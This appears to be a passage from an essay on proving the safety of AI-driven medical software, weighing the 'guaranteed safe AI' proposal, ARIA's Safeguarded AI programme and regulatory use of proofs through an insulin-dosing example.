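A proof can also describe a different system from the one in use. A patient's pump may run older software than the version engineers verified, or have a worn motor that delivers more than the software specifies. Ammann lists this mismatch among the programme's open problems. A regulator or hospital that did not produce the proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in use.

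Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a backup when the world model appears to be wrong. If a patient's glucose falls faster than any permitted value of s allows, the program can detect that the model doesn't fit and warn the patient. The backup can't simply stop the pump, because people with type 1 diabetes always need some insulin.

The proposed guarantee holds under stated assumptions, and a monitor can check some of them. The critic who called useful bounds risible supports monitoring but overlooks this when adding that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro's stronger claim, that their hardware would make violations physically impossible, does invite the criticism.

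The 2024 paper's more general reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and it is a good reason to write the model down. It also implies that we can be no more confident in the final result than we are in those beliefs.

### Who reads the proof

Computer scientists made a version of this argument long before modern AI. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, discuss it and use it in their own work. Nobody does this for proofs about programs, they argued, because those proofs are long and dull. They also argued that requirements start out informal, and that the step from an informal requirement to a formal one can't itself be formal.

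Proof checkers have largely resolved the point about reading. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a formal proof, so people need to trust only those lines. The point about requirements still holds because, as Dai and colleagues explain, no solver can check a formula against its writer's intention.

The social process could move from the proof to the specification. Few people will read a solver's proof about an insulin program, but many diabetes specialists could read a one-page list of the program's limits and assumptions and object to them. Dalrymple and colleagues count this among the main benefits of their approach, because regulators and the public can dispute a written specification but not an opaque training process.

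### The case for narrow proofs

Kong and colleagues make the strongest current argument for formal checks, and it doesn't depend on a model of the body. They propose that no output should reach a user without passing a symbolic check against hard constraints. If a neural network's answer fails, the checker returns the specific violation so that the network can try again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, a conventional solver takes over.

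They also answer the objection that real constraints are too messy for this. In drug discovery, software can enforce known chemical rules exactly while a neural network estimates toxicity. They call such partial certification "strictly better than zero certification". When a problem has no solution, a solver can return a minimal unsatisfiable core, which is a set of constraints that conflict but would stop conflicting if any one were removed. For the patient with an s between 40 and 60, the core would include both glucose limits and the range for s, which is more helpful than a guess of 7 units.

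Their controlled evidence comes from Sudoku, and they include no clinical cases. They cite three other fields, but not all of these have certificates in the strict sense. In vehicle routing, repeated correction reduced the share of routes that broke a constraint from 38.22% to 0.03%. In code generation, feedback from tests raised GPT-4's success rate from 80% to 91%, but a program that passes tests may still be wrong.

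Partial certification is better than none if people understand which part it covers. A clinician who sees "verified" beside an insulin dose may assume that the dose was verified for this patient, when the proof covers only the 10-unit limit. The Waymark team's *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* cites the guaranteed safe AI proposal but states that it does not claim provably safe AI.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

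The largest test of the proposal so far is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple originally directed the programme, and Ammann now leads it. According to Ammann, the original 2024 plan was to show advanced AI working in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

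In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ARIA stopped a project to train specialised models because general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million intended for the project towards open-source tools for modelling and verification.

ARIA's programme web page, *Safeguarded AI*, reports that the agency also dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls or plans physical processes. The programme's demonstrations now concentrate on cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyber threats, not to the difficulty of modelling the physical world. Critics would nevertheless expect proofs to work best in cybersecurity, because the program under attack is already a formal object. Ammann cites an earlier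 American project in which verified components, including an operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a crewed helicopter.

Medicine remains a possible later use. Ammann's plan lists medical-device controllers, triage workflows and clinical-trial design among its examples. The health-related project on ARIA's page concerns pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of supply processes. The page reports no proof about a clinical system. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to say what its tools can do for clinical systems.

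### A proof in a regulatory file

Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan with drug approval, where a company has to prove to experts at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a product meets safety standards. The comparison weakens their case because the evidence for a drug is mainly statistical. Clinical trials measure how often patients improve or suffer side effects, and regulators approve many drugs that are certain to harm some people.

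US law excludes some decision-support software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device. One condition, which Congress added in 2016, is that the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations. The provision doesn't mention formal proofs, and a proof wouldn't satisfy it. For example, a proof that a recommended dose can never exceed 10 units doesn't explain to a clinician why the program chose 7.

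A proof could still support specific claims in a manufacturer's file. For the insulin program, the claims and their evidence might be:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The program never recommends more than 10 units | Proof from the rules |
| If s is between 45 and 55, the reading is exact and the patient eats the meal, 7 units lead to a glucose between 70 and 180 | Proof from the rules and the world model |
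| This patient's s is between 45 and 55 | Measurements from the patient |
| The equation for G is accurate enough | Clinical studies |
| A range of 70 to 180 is appropriate | Medical judgement |
| The pump runs the verified program and delivers what it requests | Inspection, signed software and hardware tests |

A reviewer could rerun the two proofs without trusting the manufacturer, as long as the file includes the formulas and the proofs in a form that an independent program can check. The reviewer could also use the "if" condition in the second claim to identify which clinical evidence to ask for.

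Proofs are especially useful when a product changes. If the manufacturer rewrites the dosing code for a new pump, the solver can check within seconds whether the old and new versions ever recommend different doses. If they never do, the clinical evidence about the doses still applies. If the manufacturer extends the program to pregnant patients, the proof of the 10-unit limit remains valid, but the claims about s and the equation for G need new data because the response to insulin changes as pregnancy progresses.
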